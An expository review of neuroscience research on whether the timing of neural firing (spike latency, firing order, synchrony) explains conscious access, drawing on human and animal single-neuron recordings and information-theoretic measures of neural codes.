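# Neural timing and temporal coincidence as explanations of conscious access

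## Conscious access and the question of neural timing

Conscious access is the step by which information already in the brain becomes available for report, reasoning and deliberate action. Most of the information the brain processes never becomes available in this way. Neuroscientists disagree about why some does, and one family of proposals attributes it to timing. Depending on the proposal, the relevant factor is when neurons fire relative to one another, whether signals from the senses and signals returning from elsewhere in the brain arrive close together, or whether those two streams match and sustain each other. Much of the evidence for and against these proposals comes from experiments in which a person is shown the same picture twice but sees it only once.

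### The same picture, seen and missed

In *Human single-neuron responses at the threshold of conscious recognition* (2008), Quian Quiroga, Mukamel and colleagues showed familiar faces, buildings and animals to five people with epilepsy who had fine recording wires in their brains. Each picture appeared for between 33 and 264 milliseconds (ms), followed immediately by a mask, a second image that disrupts the processing of the first. At 33 ms the patients recognised the picture 47% of the time. One nerve cell in one patient's entorhinal cortex, on the inner side of the temporal lobe, responded to the World Trade Center and to no other picture in the set. At 66 ms this patient recognised the building on three trials and missed it on five. On each of the three, the cell fired five to eight times between 300 and 1,000 ms after the picture appeared, and on the other five it did not fire.

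The screen showed the same thing on all eight trials, so whatever differed was in the patient. The difference could have been in where brain activity occurred, how much of it there was, or when it happened. Judging by this one cell, it seems to have been the amount, since the cell either fired a burst or did not fire at all.

Reber, Faber and colleagues (2017) found a messier result in 21 patients in *Single-Neuron Correlates of Conscious Perception in the Human Medial Temporal Lobe*. They used the attentional blink, in which a person who spots one target in a rapid stream of images misses another that comes soon after. The patients watched 14 pictures, usually one every 150 ms, and then reported whether they had seen each of two targets. The analysis covered 79 cells that each responded to a single picture, and as a group these cells fired even when the patient had missed it. The responses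 to missed pictures were weaker, and also later and more scattered from trial to trial. In the amygdala, at the front of the medial temporal lobe, the typical cell responded 214 ms later to a missed picture than to a seen one. In the parahippocampal cortex, further back, there was practically no delay.

Reber and colleagues proposed that precise timing might be a marker of conscious perception in its own right, and their measures of delay and scatter were independent of how strongly the cells fired. The result is suggestive but somewhat fragile. Most of the timing effect came from the amygdala, which contained only 18 of the cells, and only one of the two measures of scatter reached statistical significance. The patients may also have seen some pictures and then forgotten them, since reports of seeing the second target fell from 86% when five pictures came after it to 73% when ten did.

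The location, amount and timing of neural activity all changed together here, as they usually do. Attributing conscious access to timing requires separating its effect from those of location and amount.

### Access, experience and wakefulness

Dehaene and Changeux (2011), in *Experimental and Theoretical Approaches to Conscious Processing*, ask how information gets beyond nonconscious processing and becomes an experience the person can report. They distinguish this from the everyday sense of being conscious, which is being awake. Seth and Bayne (2022), in *Theories of consciousness*, make a similar distinction between global states, such as wakefulness, dreaming and sedation, and local states, such as having a headache or smelling coffee. The patient who missed the World Trade Center was awake on every trial. Wakefulness makes seeing possible, but a finding about anaesthesia does not by itself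 explain why an alert person overlooked a picture.

Attention differs from conscious access. Dehaene and Changeux treat it as selection and cite experiments in which a target drew attention to its location while remaining invisible. The two are easy to confuse because people seem to need selection before access in a cluttered scene.

The hardest distinction to draw is between access and experience itself. The philosopher Ned Block (1995) distinguished phenomenal consciousness, what it is like to see red or feel pain, from access consciousness, in which a content is ready for use in reasoning and in the rational control of action and speech. Block considered speech the least essential of these uses, because he wanted to allow that chimpanzees have access-conscious states, but he thought it was the best practical guide to access consciousness. The standard hard case is blindsight, in which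 a patient with damage to the primary visual cortex reports seeing nothing in part of the visual field but correctly guesses that a line there was vertical. Block defined access so that such guesses do not count.

Block thinks there can be experience without access, and one of his main pieces of evidence is an experiment by George Sperling, which *Methodological issues in consciousness research* describes. People who glimpse a grid of letters feel that they saw all of them but can name only three to five. Yet if a cue picks out one row after the grid has vanished, they can name three to five letters from that row. On Block's reading, they experienced the whole grid but had access to only a fraction of it. Others dispute this reading. *Grand Challenges in Consciousness Research Across Perception, Cognition, Self, and Emotion* cites Morten Overgaard's argument that the existing data do not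 demonstrate that people experience more than they can access.

Block also questioned Francis Crick and Christof Koch's 1990 suggestion that neurons firing together in a rhythm of 35 to 75 cycles per second are the basis of experience. He granted that such a rhythm might help explain how the brain joins the colour, shape and motion of one object. But he could not see why it should produce an experience of red, or why 110 cycles per second would not do as well. The same questions apply to any theory that bases experience on a temporal pattern. Access is easier to explain, because a theory of access has to explain how a content becomes available for use, and experimenters can test for that.

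### The seen/missed comparison and the report problem

The standard method is to keep the stimulus constant, ask after each trial whether the person saw it, and compare brain activity between seen and unseen trials. Experimenters tune the stimulus so that there are enough trials of each kind. *Cortical and subcortical signatures of conscious object recognition* adjusted the contrast of each image until participants recognised it on about half of identical trials. Masking is another way to control whether people see the stimulus. Del Cul, Baillet and Dehaene (2007), in *Brain Dynamics Underlying the Nonlinear Threshold for Access to Consciousness*, note that people miss a flashed target unless the mask follows it by more than about 50 ms.

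Masking has an obvious flaw if the experimenter changes the gap to make the target visible, because seen and missed trials then differ in what was on the screen. In *Neural correlates of perceptual consciousness from within*, a review of recordings from inside the human skull, Stockart, Robin and colleagues (2026) complain that few single-neuron studies kept the display the same for seen and missed stimuli. The blink experiment did. Quian Quiroga and colleagues addressed the problem by analysing 29 responses with four recognised and four missed trials at the same duration, and the firing was still much stronger for recognised pictures.

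Comparisons of seen and unseen trials have shown fairly consistently that the earliest neural activity does not distinguish between them. *Converging Intracranial Markers of Conscious Access* summarises recordings from monkeys in which masking left the first wave of activity largely intact but reduced later activity. Dehaene and Changeux report that, in people, the first 200 ms of visual processing can be fully preserved on trials where the person denies seeing anything.

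The main weakness is that a recorded difference in brain activity may reflect the report rather than the seeing, because someone who sees a picture also judges it, remembers it and gets ready to say so. The best-known signal called into question for this reason is the P3b, a broad positive wave on the scalp roughly 300 to 500 ms after a stimulus. Dehaene and Changeux called it the most consistent electrical correlate of visibility. Researchers then began to run no-report experiments, in which people only watch and the experimenter infers what they saw by other means, and in *P3b Does Not Reflect Perceived Contrasts* the wave did not vary with how consciously people perceived the stimulus. *Towards a bridge between intracerebral and surface EEG signatures of conscious report* describes another candidate, the visual awareness negativity, which appears over the back of the head at around 200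 ms. The difference matters for a theory about timing because the two candidates put the critical event at least a tenth of a second apart.

Some findings hold even when subjects do not report what they perceive. In *A new no-report paradigm*, Hesse and Tsao (2020) showed monkeys a constant display that can be perceived in two ways, and inferred the current percept from eye movements instead of a report. The activity of many cells in face-selective cortex followed the percept. The same recordings also carried information about the picture the animal was not perceiving, so the presence of that information was not enough for awareness of the picture. In *Cortical evidence accumulation for visual perception occurs irrespective of reports*, Stockart and colleagues showed people faces near the threshold of visibility. They trained a program to distinguish seen from missed faces while 29 patients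 reported by pressing a button, then applied it while the patients only watched. It still separated stronger from weaker faces using activity in the ventral visual cortex, on the underside of the brain, but not using activity in parietal or frontal cortex.

That failure is weak evidence against a frontal contribution, as Stockart and colleagues themselves stress, because electrodes can miss a small group of cells. Dropping the button press also does not stop people from making silent judgements, and they may pay less attention when they have nothing to do.

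The opposite error, which gets less study, is to count activity as part of conscious seeing when it only comes before seeing and makes it more likely. Arousal, expectation and attention all vary from trial to trial. Reber and colleagues suggest that the late, scattered spikes in their patients might reflect a failure to direct attention to the right moment. If so, that failure could have caused both the disturbed timing and the miss. The patients also had to report what they saw, so the experiment does not rule out the report problem.

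### Neurons, and what instruments can resolve

Neurons signal with spikes, electrical pulses that last about a millisecond and all look much alike. A spike travels along the cell's output fibre to its synapses, the junctions with other neurons, where it pushes the receiving cell's voltage slightly up or down. Because each push soon fades, a neuron may fire when many small upward pushes arrive together but stay silent when the same pushes are spread out over time. This is the basic physical reason timing could matter.

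Most of the cortex, the folded outer sheet of the brain, has six layers. Its most common cells are pyramidal neurons, and the large ones span nearly its full depth. These have short input branches, or dendrites, around the cell body and one long branch, the apical dendrite, which reaches the surface layers. Bottom-up signals travel from the senses towards higher areas. Most pass through the thalamus, a hub deep in the brain, and enter the cortex mainly in its middle layers. Top-down signals return from higher areas, and many end on the apical dendrites in the surface layers. The two streams can thus reach the same cell at different points and at different times.

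The thalamus may do more than relay sensory signals. Stockart and colleagues describe recordings from five patients who looked at barely visible striped patterns. Cells in the medial and intralaminar nuclei of the thalamus responded differently to seen and missed patterns as early as 200 ms after the patterns appeared, and these nuclei influenced the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, rather than the reverse.

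How well an experimenter can observe neural timing depends on the instrument. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks blood oxygen, which reflects neural activity summed over seconds, so it is nearly useless for questions of timing. Electroencephalography (EEG) records voltages on the scalp and magnetoencephalography (MEG) records the accompanying magnetic fields, both millisecond by millisecond. They locate activity poorly because each sensor picks up a blend of sources, and different activity inside the head can produce the same pattern outside it. Ordinary electrodes inside the skull narrow the source to a few millimetres of tissue, which still contains a very large number of cells. Testing a theory about exact spike times requires microelectrodes, the only instruments here that record spikes from individual neurons.

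In people, researchers usually record single neurons with fine wires at the tips of larger electrodes that doctors have implanted to trace epileptic seizures. Most of these recordings come from the medial temporal lobe, where both experiments with missed pictures took place. Stockart and colleagues know of only two single-neuron studies of visual consciousness outside it. Quian Quiroga and colleagues think the region turns percepts into memories and, on most evidence, is not part of the recognition process. The best human data on spike timing and awareness may therefore come from cells that receive a percept after other areas have formed it.

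### Three theories that do not rest on spike timing

According to global neuronal workspace theory, which Dehaene, Changeux and others developed, information becomes conscious when a network of neurons with long-range connections, notably in prefrontal and parietal cortex, amplifies it and broadcasts it to the rest of the brain. This process starts suddenly, in what is called "ignition". The theory is mainly an account of conscious access.

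According to Victor Lamme's recurrent processing theory, the first bottom-up sweep through the visual areas is unconscious, and experience begins when higher areas send signals back and the areas interact. Lamme considers this interaction enough for experience even without attention, access or report, so his theory is about what Block calls phenomenal consciousness.

According to integrated information theory, which Giulio Tononi founded, an experience is identical to the structure of causes and effects within a physical system, to the extent that this structure cannot be reduced to independent parts. Supporters of the theory expect to find that system mainly towards the back of the cortex, and they include neurons that are ready to affect one another, whether or not those neurons are firing.

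All three theories, as their proponents summarise them in *Unpacking the complexities of consciousness* (Mudrik, Boly and colleagues), give the exact pattern of spikes a secondary role. They do make predictions about time, but on a coarser scale than the milliseconds of spike-timing proposals. In *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, researchers used electrodes inside the skull to tell whether a face or an object was on the screen. They could do this from posterior cortex for about as long as the picture stayed up, but from prefrontal cortex for only 0.2 to 0.4 seconds.

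### Trigger and content

Seth and Bayne distinguish the question of why a content is conscious from the question of why the experience has the character it has. Their example is binocular rivalry, in which one eye receives an image of a house and the other an image of a face, and the viewer sees them alternately. The first question is why the house is conscious at a given moment while the face is not. The second is why seeing a house feels the way it does, and not like hearing a bell.

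A similar distinction applies to timing. It has a trigger role if it determines whether a content becomes conscious and a content role if it specifies which content is conscious, and it could have either role without the other. The results of Reber and colleagues support at most a trigger role, because the picture could already be identified from which cell fired. Timing could have a content role if the same cells fired in one temporal pattern for the house and another for the face, but showing this would not establish that the timing has anything to do with seeing the pictures.

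The boldest proposal attributes conscious access almost entirely to timing. In *A Plastic Temporal Brain Code for Conscious State Generation*, Dresp-Langley and Durup (2009) argue that a purely temporal pattern of activity gives access to consciousness once coincidences in the signals pass a statistical threshold. Their time-bin model divides this pattern into slots of a few milliseconds, and they compare it to a bar code that opens an electronic lock. Any neurons that can produce the pattern would suffice, wherever they are in the brain, and different brain areas need not fire in synchrony. In a later paper, *Why the Brain Knows More than We Do*, the coincidence triggers an experience with its own unique temporal signature, so timing both triggers the experience and distinguishes it from others.

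Dresp-Langley and Durup aim to explain the conscious state itself, the sense that I am or I feel, and they think studies of perception and report capture only partial traces of it. The seen/missed comparison therefore bears on their model indirectly, because on their account a content that becomes conscious should come with a pattern that is absent or below threshold when the person misses it. The claim about location goes well beyond the claim that timing matters. In the human data set that ties spike timing to awareness most directly, the delay appeared in the amygdala and was practically absent a short distance further back.

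## What it means for timing to carry information

In the blink experiment, the timing of the cells' firing changed along with awareness, but that alone doesn't show that the timing carried information. It did if an observer could work out more about the picture, or about whether the patient saw it, by knowing when the cells fired than by knowing only how many times they fired.

### Kinds of neural code

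A rate code carries information in how many spikes a neuron fires in a given period, and a place code carries it in which neurons fire. Most accounts of the brain combine the two. For example, a cell that prefers a certain face fires rapidly when the face appears, and an observer needs to know both how fast the cell fired and which cell it was. Cariani and Baker (2025), in *Survey of temporal coding of sensory information*, call this combination the default assumption of neuroscience. They then review the evidence, sense by sense, for temporal codes, which carry information in when spikes occur.

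The simplest temporal code uses first-spike latency, the delay between a stimulus and a neuron's first spike. Cells in the retina, for example, fire sooner for a strong edge than for a faint one. An interspike-interval code uses the gaps between spikes. Cariani and Baker illustrate it with recordings from 51 fibres of a cat's auditory nerve during a vowel with a pitch of 80 cycles per second. One cycle at that pitch takes 12.5 ms, and gaps of that length were common. They were still common when Cariani and Baker pooled the gaps from all the fibres and ignored which part of the inner ear each fibre came from.

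In a phase code, a spike early in the cycle of an ongoing brain rhythm means something different from a spike late in the cycle. In the hippocampus, the phase at which cells fire varies with an animal's location in a maze. Nautilus' *Neurons Unexpectedly Encode Information in the Timing of Their Firing* describes a similar effect in people as they navigated and as they progressed towards abstract goals in a simulation. A code can also use the order in which several neurons fire, regardless of the exact delays between them.

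Cariani and Baker propose testing whether a code depends on place by scrambling the labels that show which neuron produced which spikes, then checking whether the message can still be read. The pitch of the vowel can still be read because the gaps between spikes are the same in many fibres. Firing order is lost, because an observer who cannot tell A from C cannot tell that A fired before B and B before C.

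Firing rate and latency are hard to separate in practice. Stronger input makes a neuron reach its firing threshold both sooner and more often, so a cell that fires more will usually fire earlier too. A difference in latency between two conditions may therefore reflect only a difference in input strength.

Another objection to latency codes is that neurons may be unable to use them. An experimenter knows when the picture appeared on the screen, but a neuron deep in the brain has no separate record of that moment from which to measure a delay. The usual reply, which Panzeri, Engel and Celotto (2026) endorse in *Contribution of spike timing to the neural code*, is that neurons can compare the timing of their inputs. If one cell fires 10 ms before another, that difference is available to any cell that receives input from both.

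### Counting the possibilities

Some arithmetic shows why temporal codes appeal to theorists. Divide a short period into ten time bins, and suppose that a neuron can fire at most once in each. An observer who counts spikes can get any number from 0 to 10, which makes 11 possible values. An observer who also notes the bins can distinguish different responses with the same count. If the neuron fires exactly three times, the number of arrangements is

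10! / (3! × 7!) = 120.

We can compare these numbers in bits, the unit of information theory. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. Identifying one of N equally likely possibilities takes log₂ N bits, so the 11 counts can carry at most 3.5 bits and the 120 arrangements at most 6.9. Across all counts there are 2¹⁰ (1,024) arrangements, which can carry at most 10 bits.

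When the possibilities are not equally likely, the general measure is entropy:

H(R) = −Σ p(r) log₂ p(r)

Here p(r) is the probability of response r, and the sum runs over all possible responses. Entropy measures how uncertain an observer is before seeing the response, and it is highest when every response is equally likely. Spike counts are rarely equally likely. If the neuron fires in each bin with probability one half, independently of the other bins, it will almost never fire zero or ten times. The entropy of the count is about 2.7 bits, which leaves about 7.3 of the 10 bits in the arrangement of the spikes.

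Entropy is only a capacity, though. A neuron that fired at random would have plenty of entropy and carry no information about anything. The information that responses carry about a stimulus S is what remains after subtracting the noise:

I(S; R) = H(R) − H(R | S)

The last term, the noise, is the entropy of the responses when the stimulus stays the same. Suppose the 120 arrangements of three spikes are equally common overall. If a given picture always produces the same arrangement, the noise is zero and the spikes can carry the full 6.9 bits. If each picture produces any of eight arrangements with equal probability, the noise is 3 bits and the spikes can carry 3.9. If each picture produces any of the 120 with equal probability, the spikes carry no information about the picture. Dresp-Langley and Durup's figure of 50 bits for their time-bin code is also a capacity, and how much of it a brain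 could use depends on the noise.

How noisy spike times are depends partly on the input. Panzeri and colleagues describe a 1995 experiment in which Zachary Mainen and Terrence Sejnowski injected current into cortical neurons. When the current was constant, the spike times varied a lot between repetitions. When it fluctuated rapidly, as the input to a neuron in a living brain does, the same neurons reproduced their spike times to within about a millisecond. Cortical neurons can therefore time their spikes precisely, but this alone does not show that the timing represents anything.

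### Windows and timescales

Researchers often disagree about whether a brain area uses a temporal code because they mean different things by precision. Panzeri and colleagues distinguish several quantities, three of which matter most here.

The encoding window is the stretch of activity that contains all the information a neuron provides about a stimulus. An experimenter finds it by lengthening the period of analysis until the information stops increasing. The encoding timescale is the coarsest resolution at which one can measure the spike times without losing information. An experimenter finds it by measuring the times more finely until additional precision adds no information. The readout timescale, which Panzeri and colleagues call the encoding-readout intersection timescale, is the finest resolution at which the encoded information affects what the animal does. It can be coarser than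 the encoding timescale but never finer, because the animal cannot use information that the spikes do not contain.

Panzeri and colleagues call a code truly temporal only when the encoding window is longer than the encoding timescale. If the two are equal, the window provides only a spike count, and the timing of spikes within it adds nothing. The condition also excludes some codes in which spike times do carry information. When a light flickers, for example, a visual cell's firing rises and falls with it, so its spike times carry information about the flicker. But this can be a rate code in which the rate changes quickly because the light does.

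An experiment on rats' whiskers meets the condition. The researchers deflected one whisker at a time and recorded from the touch cortex to see whether the spikes revealed which whisker had moved. A whisker's identity does not change over time, so the spikes could not simply be following changes in the stimulus. The encoding window was 30 to 40 ms and the encoding timescale was 5 ms, so the window contained six to eight distinguishable moments. A neuron usually fired no more than once in that window, so its spike count could distinguish little more than firing from silence, which is at most 1 bit. With timing included, one spike in any of eight slots, or none, gives nine possibilities and up to 3.2 bits. In effect, the cortex used a first-spike latency code.

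The encoding timescale differs greatly between the senses. In the primary sensory areas of the cortex, Panzeri and colleagues put it at 2–5 ms for touch, 5–10 ms for hearing, 10–100 ms for vision and for smell, and over 100 ms for taste. It tends to be finer before the signal reaches the cortex, from less than 1 ms to a few milliseconds in the thalamus and the sensory nerves. Most experiments on conscious access use vision, for which the relevant resolution may be ten times coarser than for touch or hearing. Evidence of millisecond coding from whiskers or the ear therefore does not carry over to them.

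Panzeri and colleagues use an imaginary neuron to show how the readout timescale can differ from the encoding timescale. The neuron fires about 10 ms after one animal picture appears, usually twice, and about 90 ms after another appears, usually three times. Someone who knew the spike times, even to the nearest 50 ms, could always tell the pictures apart. But if the rest of the brain only counts spikes, the viewer will confuse the pictures whenever the neuron fires one spike too many or too few. In that case, the timing carries information but makes no difference to what the viewer perceives.

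### Four tests

A claim that timing matters for conscious access can pass some of the following four tests and fail others. The information test is whether spike times carry more information than spike counts. The readout test is whether the person or animal uses the extra information. The awareness test is whether spike times differ between trials in which a person consciously perceives a stimulus and trials in which they miss it. The causal test is whether shifting the spikes in time, without changing their number, changes what the person perceives.

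Animal studies have firmly established that the timing of neural activity can carry information about a stimulus. Panzeri and colleagues cite many experiments in which averaging the activity over time discarded a considerable part of that information. *Texture is encoded in precise temporal spiking patterns in primate somatosensory cortex* reaches the same conclusion for monkeys touching textured surfaces, and also reports that firing rate and timing together predicted texture perception better than either alone. However, the texture ratings came from people, and the monkeys were doing an unrelated visual task, so the comparison cannot show that any individual used the timing.

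The results for readout are mixed. Von Heimendahl, Itskov and colleagues (2007), in *Neuronal Activity in Rat Barrel Cortex Underlying Texture Discrimination*, recorded from rats that used their whiskers to tell rough surfaces from smooth ones. Average firing was higher for rough surfaces, and they proposed firing rate as the fundamental code. Mazzoni, Zuo and colleagues (2013), in *Spike timing in rat somatosensory cortex contributes to behavior*, examined spike times after whisker contact in a texture task and noted that it was still unknown whether the extra information in timing mattered for behaviour. Panzeri and colleagues describe the subsequent analysis, which compared spikes and choices trial by trial. Rats were more likely to choose correctly when the millisecond-precise spike times pointed to the correct texture. Spike counts over tens of milliseconds were much more weakly related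 to choice.

McGuire, Telian and colleagues (2016) found the opposite in *Short Time-Scale Sensory Coding in S1 during Discrimination of Whisker Vibrotactile Sequences*, after training rats to distinguish rapid series of whisker movements. Just over half of the units they recorded in the touch cortex followed the movements at a resolution of 20 ms or finer. Yet the rats appeared to judge by the average speed over about 150 ms and ignore the finer timing. Luna and colleagues also found that firing rates in the touch cortex over several tens of milliseconds matched behaviour better than precise spike times did. Which timescale an animal uses probably depends on the task, since telling apart two coarsely different surfaces does not require fine timing.

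Few experiments come close to the causal test. In one series, Yang and Zador trained rats to tell whether electrical pulses at two nearby points in the cortex came simultaneously or slightly apart. The rats could detect gaps as short as 1 ms in the touch cortex, 3 ms in the auditory cortex and 15 ms in the visual cortex, which are close to the encoding timescales for the same senses. Since only the gap between the pulses changed, the rats must have been sensitive to timing itself or to something that the timing altered later in processing. The experiments show that rats can learn to detect such gaps, but not that they rely on them in ordinary perception.

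An experiment by Gill and colleagues is more relevant to whether a stimulus is detected at all. They used light to activate small groups of cells in the mouse olfactory bulb, the brain's first stage for processing smell. The mice detected the activation more easily when the cells fired within roughly 10 ms of each other. Cariani and Baker add an example in which timing changes the content of perception. Certain black-and-white flicker patterns make people see colours, and electrical stimulation with the same temporal patterns produces flashes of the same colours. The causal test requires the number of spikes to stay the same, and neither Cariani and Baker nor Panzeri and colleagues report that it did in these experiments.

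Panzeri and colleagues explain why a strict version of this experiment is difficult. Neighbouring cells often respond to the same stimulus at different times, so a pulse that drives them all together alters the message unpredictably. An experimenter would need to know when each cell normally fires and then control each one individually.

### Single neurons and awareness in people

Nobody has run the causal test on conscious access with single neurons in people. Stockart and colleagues list seven studies that instead recorded single human neurons and compared their responses to perceived and unperceived stimuli. In their summaries, only the blink experiment by Reber and colleagues has a difference in response timing between seen and missed stimuli as its main result. The other six mainly concern how strongly cells fired.

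Reber and colleagues measured firing rate, first-spike latency and the scatter of responses across trials. Latency in the amygdala passed the awareness test, but they did not run the information test. In their commentary on the experiment, *Single-Neuron Correlates of Awareness during Attentional Blinks*, Fu and Rutishauser (2018) took the result to suggest that fast and reliable responses are a critical part of the mechanism of consciousness.

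Missed pictures may simply send weaker input to the medial temporal lobe, which would make cells there reach their threshold later, fire fewer spikes, and vary more in their timing from trial to trial. The statistical measures of delay and scatter did not depend on the strength of firing, but weaker input could still have produced all three effects. A delay of about 200 ms is also longer than even the coarsest encoding timescale for vision, so the finding has little bearing on theories that rely on patterns a few milliseconds wide. The delay is also measured from when the picture appeared, so the brain can use it only if some other signal marks that moment.

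Most other work on the medial temporal lobe measured firing rate. For instance, *Single-cell recordings in the human medial temporal lobe* describes an experiment in which people looked for a change between pictures. Cells fired more to their preferred picture when people noticed the change than when they missed it. This review, too, links these cells to memory rather than to perception itself.

During binocular rivalry, some neurons become active before the perceived image changes. In *Human single neuron activity precedes emergence of conscious perception*, medial frontal cells in patients became active about 2 seconds before the change, regardless of which image was about to appear. Medial temporal cells that preferred one image became active about 1 second before the change. Stockart and colleagues report a similar result from microelectrode arrays in the lateral occipital cortex, where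 researchers could tell from firing rates which category the patient would report, up to 1.5 seconds before the report.

These results are evidence for a rate code, even though they concern when activity changes, because the cells fire faster and the increase happens to begin early. Rivalry also poses a problem for explanations based on latency from stimulus onset, since both images stay on the screen and there is no new onset from which to measure a delay. A temporal explanation of the switches would have to use the intervals between spikes, their phase or their order, and these studies report none of those. *Single-neuron correlates of visual consciousness in human lateral occipital complex* compares the human cells with those of macaques, in which 60–90% of neurons in the inferior temporal cortex change their level of activity with what the animal perceives.

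In *Subcortical correlates of consciousness with human single neuron recordings*, Pereira, Faivre and colleagues (2025) recorded from neurons below the cortex during 36 operations to implant deep brain stimulators for Parkinson's disease or tremor, with the patients awake. While a microelectrode recorded from the thalamus or the subthalamic nucleus, a small structure beneath the thalamus that helps regulate movement, a device on the patient's palm vibrated for 100 ms. The researchers adjusted the strength of the vibration so that the patient felt it about half the time. Patients waited before saying aloud whether they had felt it, which reduced the chance that the recordings reflected preparation for the answer.

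Of the 35 neurons with good enough data, 8 fired differently when the patient felt the vibration than when the patient missed it. The differences began an average of 160 ms after the vibration started and lasted about 100 ms. Six of the eight fired more on missed trials, contrary to the idea that awareness simply means more activity. Pereira and colleagues suggest that the subthalamic nucleus, which inhibits the cortex, may raise the amount of evidence a person needs before a sensation becomes conscious.

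Pereira and colleagues measured firing rate, and their method would probably have hidden a finer temporal code. They smoothed the spikes using a bell-shaped curve with a standard deviation of 40 ms and counted a difference only if it lasted at least 80 ms. The cortex encodes touch on a timescale of 2–5 ms. A 5 ms shift in spike timing between felt and missed trials, with no change in spike count, would have left almost no trace in their analysis. The experiment is therefore not evidence for or against a temporal code. The sample is also small, at eight cells, each from a different patient, and patients reported a vibration on about a quarter of the trials without one.

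The clearest human evidence that temporal patterns carry information comes from an experiment that did not study awareness. In *Neuronal Sequences in Population Bursts Encode Information in Human Cortex*, Xie, Wittig and colleagues (2024) placed small grids of electrodes in the anterior temporal lobe of eight people with epilepsy. The patients saw pictures for half a second each and sorted them into animals, objects, people and places. About once a second, many cells fired together in a burst lasting 50–150 ms. The bursts did not occur at a fixed time relative to the picture's appearance, but the order in which cells fired within them tended to differ between categories.

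Xie and colleagues ranked the cells in each burst by when they fired and worked out a typical order for each category. For a burst they had left out, they then guessed the category from the typical order it most resembled. They were right 29.1% of the time, against 25% by chance. The same method identified which of four US presidents was pictured 29.0% of the time. Firing rates gave better guesses, with 38.8% correct for the four categories, but that analysis used more than a second of activity from each trial rather than a single burst.

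Because cells that fire more also tend to fire earlier, Xie and colleagues had to rule out that firing order merely reflected firing rate. Across cells, rate correlated moderately with latency from the appearance of the picture (−0.43) but hardly at all with position within a burst (−0.09). In groups of five cells chosen because their spike counts did not differ significantly between categories, order alone still identified the category 28.2% of the time, compared with 24.4% for shuffled data. A cell's spike count and rank together gave more information than the sum of what each gave separately.

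This passes the information test, but the effect is tiny. If the wrong guesses fall evenly on the other three categories, 29.1% accuracy from firing order corresponds to less than a hundredth of a bit per burst, and the result from firing rates corresponds to about 0.07 bits per trial. Both figures are far below the capacities calculated by counting possible arrangements. They probably understate the information in the cortex, since each recording sampled only about 117 cells, and accuracy from firing order improved faster than accuracy from rates as Xie and colleagues included more cells.

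The experiment leaves the other tests open. The patients sorted about 96% of the pictures correctly, so there were few errors to use in checking whether firing order influenced their answers. The pictures stayed on the screen long enough to be seen, so there were no missed trials to compare. To apply the awareness test, researchers would have to show pictures near the threshold of visibility and check whether the firing order breaks down when the patient misses one, even if the number of spikes does not change.

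The code that Xie and colleagues found also depends on which neurons produce it. An observer can recognise the firing order for "animal" only by knowing which cell is which. The result is therefore evidence for a timing code within a particular set of neurons, not for one that would work whichever neurons fired.

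## Synchronous firing

The best-known proposal about neural timing concerns cells that fire at the same time. It began as an answer to a puzzle about vision and later became a theory of consciousness.

### The binding problem

Separate groups of visual neurons respond to colour, shape and motion. When someone looks at a red vertical bar next to a green horizontal one, the cells for red, green, vertical and horizontal all fire. The same cells would fire if the colours were swapped, so their firing rates don't determine which colour goes with which bar. This is the binding problem. In 1981 the theorist Christoph von der Malsburg proposed that the brain solves it with timing, so that the cells for red and vertical fire together, and the cells for green and horizontal fire together at slightly different moments. This is called binding by synchrony. Cheadle, Bauer and colleagues (2008), in *Spatial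 structure affects temporal judgments*, call it a computationally parsimonious mechanism, and it spares the brain from needing a dedicated cell for every combination of features.

In the late 1980s, Wolf Singer, Andreas Engel, Charles Gray and others found support for the idea in the visual cortex of cats. They recorded from sites several millimetres apart whose cells responded to different parts of the visual field. When a single long bar moved across both parts, the cells at the two sites fired in a shared rhythm. When two short bars crossed the same parts in opposite directions, the cells still responded but no longer fired in synchrony. The synchrony depended on a feature of the whole scene that neither group could detect alone.

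*Will We Ever Have Conscious Machines?* traces the 40 Hz hypothesis, Crick and Koch's 1990 suggestion about fast rhythms, to these recordings. The name refers to a typical rhythm of 40 cycles per second (hertz, or Hz). According to *Oscillatory Correlates of Visual Consciousness*, the hypothesis is that synchronised oscillations bind activity in different places, and that synchronised activity in the gamma band, roughly 30–100 Hz, is a neural correlate of conscious perception. These claims are separate because the brain could use synchrony to group the parts of a scene that the person never consciously sees, so evidence for binding is not automatically evidence about conscious access.

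The most direct early evidence for the second claim also came from cats. In 1997 Pascal Fries, Singer and others used binocular rivalry and inferred from the cats' eye movements which pattern they perceived. The cats had squints, so most of their visual cells responded to only one eye. *Oscillatory Correlates of Visual Consciousness* reports that gamma synchrony directly indicated which pattern the cat was perceiving. The patterns did not change, so the experiment closely resembles the seen/missed comparison.

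### What synchrony can and cannot convey

With the two bars, synchrony conveys one bit, which is whether red is paired with vertical or with horizontal. The rest of the message, that the scene contains red, green, a vertical bar and a horizontal bar, depends on which cells are firing, so it is a place code. Cariani and Baker's test of scrambling the labels shows this, because an observer who did not know which neuron produced which spikes could still tell that there were two groups, but not what either group represented.

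Synchrony also differs from a temporal code, in which the particular arrangement of spikes is the message. There are 120 ways for a neuron to fire three times in ten time bins. Two such neurons are synchronous if they fire in the same bins, whichever of the 120 arrangements they share. If both fired one bin later, they would be just as synchronous, but the arrangement, and so the message, would be different.

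Synchrony can keep only a few groups of neurons apart. One cycle at 40 Hz lasts 25 ms. If each group needs its own 5 ms to stay distinct from the next, the brain can separate only five groups at a time.

Synchrony alone contributes very little to the content of experience, because it can specify how features go together but not what they are. Under the 40 Hz hypothesis, synchrony also triggers conscious access, but nothing about binding implies this.

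### Objections to binding by synchrony

In *Synchrony unbound*, Michael Shadlen and Anthony Movshon (1999) argued that binding by synchrony is incomplete even as an account of binding. It describes how the brain might mark features as belonging together, but not how it works out that they do. In the cat experiments, the brain had to determine that the long bar was one object before synchrony could signal it. Shadlen and Movshon also doubted that the primary visual cortex, the source of much of the evidence, is where the brain works out which parts of a scene form an object.

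Their other main objection is that a few synchronous spikes from cells that respond to the same object would be hard for a cortical neuron to pick out, because it receives thousands of inputs and many are active at any moment. If it has 5,000 inputs that each fire ten times a second, about 50 spikes arrive every millisecond, or 250 in any 5 ms window, whether or not the senders are coordinated.

The effect of synchronous firing on a receiving neuron depends on how many cells synchronise and how well the neuron picks out near-simultaneous inputs. In experiments by Yang and Zador, rats learned to detect gaps of a few milliseconds between electrical pulses, which shows that the cortex can be sensitive to such differences. But an electrical pulse drives many neighbouring cells at once, which produces a much stronger signal than a few cells synchronising on their own.

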